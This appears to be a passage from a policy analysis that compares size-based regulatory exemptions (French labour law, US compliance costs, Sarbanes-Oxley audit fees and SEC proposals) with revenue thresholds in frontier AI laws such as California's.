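In an earlier version of the study, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost the French economy less than 1% of GDP if wages can adjust freely, and more than 5% if they can't fall. In both cases workers lose the most and large firms lose somewhat. Small firms gain because covered firms hire less, so exempt firms can hire more easily and face weaker competition.

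The French result supports the legislators who wanted to spare small developers. It also fits the earlier Cournot example, in which the large firms lose if the law exempts the small one. But the French rules act like a cost on every worker and so change how much a firm produces, while most duties in frontier AI laws are fixed costs.

French firms responded to the rules by employing fewer people, which helped the exempt firms recruit. Frontier AI laws may have the opposite effect. They make covered developers hire more people who can judge whether a model is dangerous, so exempt laboratories may have to pay more for the same specialists.

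France also has enough employers for economists to detect a cluster at 49 employees, whereas there are still too few AI models near a compute threshold to detect anything similar. A frontier developer sells the same model around the world and can spread the cost of one safety programme over all those sales, while a small French firm often has only local customers to cover the cost of the French rules.

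### Which American firms spend the most on compliance

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates the share of a firm's wage bill spent on complying with government rules of all kinds. It combines records of the occupations in American workplaces with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. From 2002 to 2014, the average share was between 1.34% and 3.33%.

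The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* reports that the share of wages spent on compliance rises with firm size up to around 500 employees, then falls. At its peak, the share is 47% higher than among small firms and 18% higher than among large ones. If small firms spend 1% of wages on compliance, mid-sized firms spend 1.47% and large ones about 1.25%. Trebbi and colleagues suggest that this pattern comes from fixed costs, rules that exempt small firms, and differences in enforcement. Exemptions keep the share low for small firms. Once a firm has outgrown an exemption, further growth spreads the fixed cost over more wages.

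An earlier version by Trebbi and Zhang (2022) measured the size of individual workplaces instead of whole firms and also found a peak at about 500 employees. But the method counts only the firm's own staff. The Cato Institute's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, a summary of the research, cites surveys in which outside advisers account for 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. Those figures cover whole industries, and a firm with ten employees is more likely to leave its compliance work to an outside accountant, so the method probably understates the burden on the smallest firms.

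Audit fees seem at first to contradict the finding, because they are largest relative to revenue at the smallest companies. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* gives median audit fees as a share of revenue in 2004, separately for companies that filed the new reports on internal controls and those that did not.

| Market value | Companies that did not file | Companies that filed | Difference (percentage points) |
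|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $75 million | 0.79% | 1.14% | 0.35 |
| $75–250 million | 0.35% | 0.56% | 0.21 |
| $250–500 million | 0.26% | 0.40% | 0.14 |
| $500–700 million | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.10 |
| $700 million–$1 billion | 0.12% | 0.25% | 0.13 |
| Above $1 billion | 0.07% | 0.13% | 0.06 |

The last column is a rough measure of what the new duty added, since the two groups of companies may differ in other ways. The added cost mostly falls as company size rises. With an exemption, companies below the line pay nothing extra, and the heaviest added burden moves to the next group, at 0.21 points. Trebbi and colleagues found the same hump. Congress saw the problem too, and the 2010 law that made the exemption permanent also required the SEC to study how to ease the rule for companies worth between $75 million and $250 million (Posner 2011, *SEC Study of SOX 404(b) and Issuers with Public Float*).

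This evidence supports the worry about developers just above a threshold, though the 500-employee peak reflects many industries and laws. In California, the peak would be just above $500 million in revenue, regardless of the number of employees.

The gap between mid-sized and large firms is also much smaller than it would be if compliance were a purely fixed cost. If a firm with 500 employees and one with 50,000 spent the same amount, compliance would equal about a hundred times as large a share of the smaller firm's wages. The actual difference is 18%, so large firms must do far more compliance work in total. The burden may be less even in frontier AI, because a small laboratory and a large one can each have one flagship model to test. But the hundredfold gap between a $600 million developer and a $65 billion one is probably an upper limit, because it assumes identical safety programmes.

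Wages are also a smaller share of spending in AI because chips cost so much. If wages are a fifth of a laboratory's spending, compliance that costs 3% of wages is 0.6% of the total. But a measure based on wages leaves out delay, which could hurt a laboratory behind the leaders more than the compliance spending does.

### Where the studies agree

The three fields with size limits point the same way on most questions, but the evidence is uneven.

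| Rules | Firms below the line | Evidence of a cliff | Firms above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley audits, $75 million float | Avoided a large rise in audit fees | Modest bunching until 2009, little after | Added cost heaviest just above the line |
| French labour law, 50 employees | Gained | Cluster below 50 employees | Large firms lost, though less than workers |
| US regulation in general, many limits | Lowest share of wages | Not tested at any one limit | Share of wages peaks at about 500 employees |
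| GDPR, little relief by size | Not tested | Not tested | Smaller vendors lost share, mostly for a few months |

Exemptions protect firms below the threshold, but firms that outgrow them face a jump in costs while those costs are still large relative to their size. Researchers mainly disagree about how much the jump matters. Gao and colleagues found that companies cut investment to avoid it, and Ewens and colleagues infer a heavy cost, while Dharmapala found that few companies reacted and that hardly any did after 2009. Dharmapala's result is probably the better guide to how AI developers will behave near a threshold, because frontier developers grow fast and compliance is cheap relative to their other costs.

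Lawmakers can also make the jump smaller. In May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring the auditor's attestation only from companies with a float of at least $2 billion for two years in a row (Goodwin, *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies*, 2026). The requirement would also apply only after a company had filed reports for 60 consecutive months (Venable, *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform*, 2026).

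If California required two consecutive years of revenue above $500 million, a laboratory that first passed that threshold in 2028 would have until January 2030 to prepare, a year longer than it has now. But a company near the threshold could stay exempt by falling below it every other year. A 60-month wait would be far too long for AI, because ChatGPT has existed for less time than that and a newcomer could become a leader within it.

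Broad exemptions can also remove most of a law's effect. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, pointed out to the SEC that under its proposal about 81% of the American companies it analysed would not need the attestation, including those already exempt. Georgiev argues that Congress meant lighter duties for new companies to be temporary, and that the SEC would make them the permanent norm.
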